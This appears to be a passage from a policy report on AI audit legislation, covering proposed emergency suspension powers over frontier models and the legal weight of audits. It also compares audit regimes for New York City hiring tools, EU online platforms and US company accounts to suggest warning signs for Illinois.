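| Amodei's June 2026 proposal | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas, in light of an outside assessment | The government |
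| Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge |

OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison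 for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Suppose an IVO finds that Linden's safeguards against biological weapons are weak, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The secretary could argue that the risk is present because the model is available now. Linden could reply that this reading would make almost every catastrophic risk imminent. Congress should settle what "present" means before passing the bill, because weak safeguards are the kind of problem an IVO is likely to find.

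Amodei's proposal avoids this problem because it doesn't require the danger to be imminent. He would limit the government's power to his four areas of risk and include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The legislative proposal that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay would also base civil penalties on a company's global revenue and increase them for repeated violations. A penalty of 1% of revenue, for example, would cost Linden $40 million.

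Anthropic's October draft was narrower. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of casualties or damage on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

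The federal government has already restricted a model without an audit. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to disable foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models after officials learned that users could bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released days earlier. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concludes that the country still had no clear answer on who should make such decisions or what evidence should justify them.

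The FRONTIER Act would partly answer this by making its emergency orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to explain their reasons, and a developer could challenge a final order in court. But a future administration could try to avoid these limits by citing a different reason for the restriction, such as trade or foreign policy.

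The argument for letting officials block releases is that a fine comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. But officials may be wrong or may favour one company over another, and a delay keeps a useful model from its users. Short orders with written reasons and a quick hearing reduce these risks.

A compliance audit would be a poor basis for blocking a release. In the earlier example, Rowan broke a strict promise, while Juniper kept a weak one and released a more dangerous model. A rule that blocked releases after a failed compliance audit would stop Rowan but not Juniper. An adequacy assessment is a better basis because the assessor has to judge how dangerous the model is.

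### The effect of an audit in court

Suppose criminals use a Linden model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Linden in California for releasing the model carelessly. Linden wants to show the court that it had an independent audit.

According to GovBuddy's copy of SB 813, the fact that someone has performed an audit to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This applies whatever the auditor found, so Linden could raise a bad audit as evidence that it took safety seriously, though the hospital would surely point to the findings. The act also provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable.

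Passing the audit doesn't protect Linden in court under the Illinois act. The act creates no right to sue over violations of it, but it doesn't affect people's other legal rights. The hospital could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and try to use as evidence Kestrel's published report, which shows that Linden released a model before finishing a safety test.

An audit could have a stronger effect by creating a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. SB 813 originally offered this to developers of certified models, and the Ohio and Minnesota bills would make a similar presumption harder to overcome. Supporters can argue that developers need a substantial reward to volunteer for a demanding audit, since a bad report can be used against them. A predictable benefit would also help insurers set prices. A developer that paid for a thorough check and fixed every problem should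 also be in a better position than one that never checked.

There are also good reasons to limit the effect. Kestrel tested whether Linden followed its own rules, which may have been too weak to prevent the attack. Kestrel checked only a sample, and Linden may have changed the model since. A strong presumption would make lenient auditors more attractive, because their approval would be worth more in court. It would also put the burden on the hospital, which has the least access to Linden's records.

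SB 813's rule suits a compliance audit because it lets Linden show that it followed a procedure while the hospital argues that the procedure was inadequate. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law the same way, as evidence of care that isn't conclusive. The audit should count for little if it never examined the safeguards that failed. Kestrel's work on biological tests and approvals would reveal almost nothing about Linden's precautions against cyberattacks.

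A stronger presumption could be reasonable after an adequacy assessment by an examiner that the developer did not choose. Legislators should limit the presumption to the risks and model version that the examiner assessed, and end it if the developer refused a recommended correction. The injured person's lawyers should also be able to read the unredacted report under a court's confidentiality order, because they could hardly rebut findings they had not seen.

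## Judging whether an audit law works: hiring tools, online platforms and company accounts

Illinois does not require any frontier developer to have an audit before 2028, so evidence on whether audit laws work has to come from other fields. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In the United States, a public board re-examines the audits of company accounts.

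### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using this tool as long as it publishes the figure.

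In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues studied the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents as a job-seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

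These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. If the students found nothing, the employer might have:

- had no automated hiring tool;
- not known about the law;
- decided that the law didn't apply to its tool;
- still been looking for an auditor;
- paid for an audit and kept the results private;
- sent its notices directly to applicants;
- posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

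Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law, because they can't tell whether the law applies to it.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. Two companies could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that an employer can properly say it is not covered if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. When Wright and colleagues wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply.

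The published results also looked surprisingly good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

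An employer could have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would help the people suing.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every bias audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection. Some employers and auditors had erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

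Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could have ratios below 0.8 after allowing for missing data this way.

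Both studies therefore show more about whether employers published audits than about whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether discrimination has risen or fallen under the law.

### How the city enforced its law

The New York State comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they checked the same companies.

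Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI, a consultancy that helps employers with such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They explain that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore checked companies that had made some effort to comply and missed any that had ignored the law entirely.

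The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even with a better helpline, applicants would rarely know that a tool had rejected them or that the employer should have had it audited.

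The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them will see little evidence of violations. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including monitoring whether companies renew their audits each year and getting technical help from another city office. It declined to set up a way to find violations without complaints or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it might review some.

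The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law-firm alert from November, reports that it has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These steps make better enforcement possible, but penalties or corrections in the cases the comptroller identified would be stronger evidence that enforcement has improved.

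Illinois has avoided some of New York's problems. Its audit duty depends on computing and revenue, which are easier to verify than how much weight a manager gives to a score. It will cover perhaps a handful of companies instead of thousands of employers. Developers must also send their redacted audit reports to state officials, who will still have the old report when a developer posts a new one.

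But a New York auditor applies a fixed formula to counts of applicants, while an Illinois auditor must judge whether a company kept its promises and whether its managers have enough authority. If city officials missed at least 16 potential problems in formula-based audits, Illinois officials could easily miss problems in reports that rely on judgment.

### The largest online platforms in Europe

The European audits are closer to the Illinois ones, because they examine how a few very large technology companies comply with a long list of duties. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company complies, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of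 Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the rules for the audit report. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The report must state the period it covers, which the Illinois act does not require.

Accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits of social media platforms, lists EY as the auditor of Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG as TikTok's. *Doing Audits Right* (2025), on how auditors should sample a platform's content, cites EY reports on nine services, including Google Search, YouTube, Snapchat and Apple's App Store. Together, the two studies show that EY audited at least ten services.

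The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, and about two years later large firms had completed audits of a kind that hardly existed before. This is encouraging for Illinois in one respect, because accounting firms may be ready for the Illinois audits just as quickly.

The concentration of work in one firm is less encouraging, because the DSA leaves auditors to interpret some of its duties. "Reasonable assurance" describes how confident the auditor must be in the conclusion, not how well the platform must perform. For example, *Beyond the Checkbox* discusses the duty to offer users recommendations that don't depend on profiling them. Any user can check whether the option exists, but auditors might disagree about whether a platform complies if it puts the option five menus deep and switches it off every time the user closes the app.

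If the same firm audits ten services, its answer to such a question could become the working standard for all of them. Their reports would then be easy to compare, but they could all contain the same mistake. A regulator should ask auditors to publish their interpretation of each vague duty, so that people outside the firm can challenge it. Illinois will have the same problem with "substantially complied" if one or two firms do most of the audits there.

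European auditors also have to decide how much checking is enough. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes draft EU rules that told auditors to consider three risks:

- **Inherent risk:** the service could break a rule if nobody took precautions.
- **Control risk:** the platform's own checks could fail to prevent or catch the problem.
- **Detection risk:** the auditor could miss it too.

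Accountants often multiply such risks together. Suppose the inherent risk is 40%, the platform's checks miss a quarter of problems, and the auditor misses a fifth of those that remain. The chance that a problem occurs and goes undetected is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%. If the auditor does less work and misses three fifths, the chance rises to 6%. An auditor of a frontier AI developer could use the same reasoning but would have little data for the estimates, because a developer may release only a few major models a year, whereas a platform makes millions of decisions about posts.

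The DSA also has stronger rules than Illinois on what happens after the audit. Within a month of receiving recommendations, a platform must report how it will carry them out or explain why it won't. It may remove confidential material from the public version of its audit, as Pinterest did in 2024, but regulators get the complete report. The platform must also keep the documents behind its risk assessments for at least three years, and regulators can ask for them.

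These rules let researchers judge the audits by their results. An investigation that follows a negative opinion is only weak evidence that the audit mattered, because the European Commission also acts on complaints and its own inquiries. A better test is whether the platform met the auditor's timetable for each recommendation and whether the next audit confirmed the correction. Researchers could apply the same test to the recommendations in each Illinois report, although developers there don't have to reply to them.

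### Company accounts in the United States

Audits often go wrong even in financial auditing, a mature profession with detailed standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets, the largest every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors did enough work to support their opinions.

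Part I.A of an inspection report lists the most serious findings, in which the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. The "deficiency rate" usually means the share of inspected audits with such a finding. Recent rates come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026), PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

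| Audits inspected | Deficiency rate | A year later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the Big Four | 20% (2024) | 8% (2025) | Flook |
| By all inspected firms | 46% (2023) | 39% (2024) | PCAOB |
| By firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% (2023) | 61% (2024) | Thomson Reuters |
| Of brokerage firms | Over 75% (2024) | 66% (2025) | Bloomberg Tax |

Size alone does not explain the differences. BDO and Grant Thornton, which are also large enough to be inspected every year, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported problems in about half of the inspected audits at eight mid-sized firms. The figures still suggest that Illinois should not expect a new firm to do reliable work just because it has signed a few reports.

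A company's accounts can be accurate even if the audit of them was flawed. Suppose a company reports $80 million of goods in its warehouses, and its auditor never checks whether they exist. The audit is deficient, but the goods may all be there. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The distinction is sound, although the center represents audit firms and so has an interest in drawing it.

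The low number of corrections doesn't prove that the other 311 sets of accounts were right, because some errors may remain undiscovered, especially if nobody did the missing work. Similarly, if an auditor failed to check a frontier AI developer's biological tests, the model might still be safe, but the auditor's report would give the public no good reason to think so.

The 8% deficiency rate is not an estimate for all Big Four audits, because inspectors concentrate on particular audits and areas of risk. The center adds that deficiency rates may not be comparable between firms or years. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The rise and later fall could reflect changes in audit quality, in how strict inspectors were, or both.

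George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, suspects that leniency explains part of the latest fall. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about twice the actual 8%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and he puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

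Kramer points to political pressure on the inspectors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the board can remove findings before publication. Kramer admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. The PCAOB's acting chair had already reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new members joined, which is some evidence against Kramer's theory. But the preliminary results don't show that the improvement was as large as the final figures suggest.

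The Gujarat experiment showed how useful re-checks can be, but Illinois has no equivalent of the PCAOB to do them. Kramer's doubts show that the people who do the re-checking also need oversight. If Illinois creates an inspector of AI auditors, it should publish how the inspector chooses audits to re-check and record any finding that officials later remove.

### Warning signs in Illinois after 2028

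The three systems suggest warning signs that observers should look for once Illinois developers start publishing audit reports. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so observers should treat it as a reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | What to examine | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer decides it is not covered | Its revenue, including affiliates, and the total computing used to train its models | It is below one of the thresholds |
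| Every audit reaches the same clean opinion | Whether the auditors describe different tests, samples and weaknesses | The developers complied, and one firm reused its standard wording |
| Heavy redaction | Whether dates, model names and reasons for deviations are missing | The details would help an attacker |
| Nobody re-checks the auditors | Whether officials or a second examiner have repeated any of the work | Officials re-checked some work in private |
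| Nobody acts on findings | Whether the same deviation appears in the next report | The developer needed more than a year to fix it |

The act sets no date for finishing an audit, so a developer might reasonably publish nothing until early 2029, and a missing report will mean little before then. If a company that appears to qualify still has not published one by mid-2029, officials should ask why.

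Whether a developer meets the threshold may depend on how it counts its computing. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it later. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the developer would fall below it if it left out the later training. Outsiders can only roughly estimate such figures. The state could ask any developer near the threshold for its calculation, which would avoid much of the uncertainty that researchers faced in New York.

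Several years of clean opinions would be more suspicious than one. Suppose Illinois covers six developers, and each has a 30% chance of a material deviation in a given year. If the auditors catch every deviation and the cases are independent, the chance that all six get clean opinions that year is 0.7^6, or about 12%. The chance of three such years in a row is about 0.2%. An observer would not know the true rate of deviations, but would have good reason to doubt a long run of perfect results from companies that release new models under pressure.

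Clean opinions could also reflect weaker frameworks, so an observer should compare both the frameworks and the audit reports from year to year.

Comparing redactions across developers is more useful than counting blacked-out pages. If five companies publish the dates of their biological tests and a sixth redacts its own for security reasons, the sixth should have to explain why publishing its dates would be more dangerous.

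Six audits a year would be too few for a meaningful deficiency rate. One seriously flawed audit would make the rate 17% and two would make it 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a second examiner could review part of every audit, instead of a sample of audits, and publish its findings on each.

Illinois could also check its own officials through its auditor general, who examines public agencies much as New York's comptroller does. In 2030, the auditor general could review every material deviation described in the first reports and establish who read about it, whether anyone asked the developer for an explanation, and whether the developer fixed it. The attorney general does not need to sue over every deviation, but the office should record its reasons when it decides not to.
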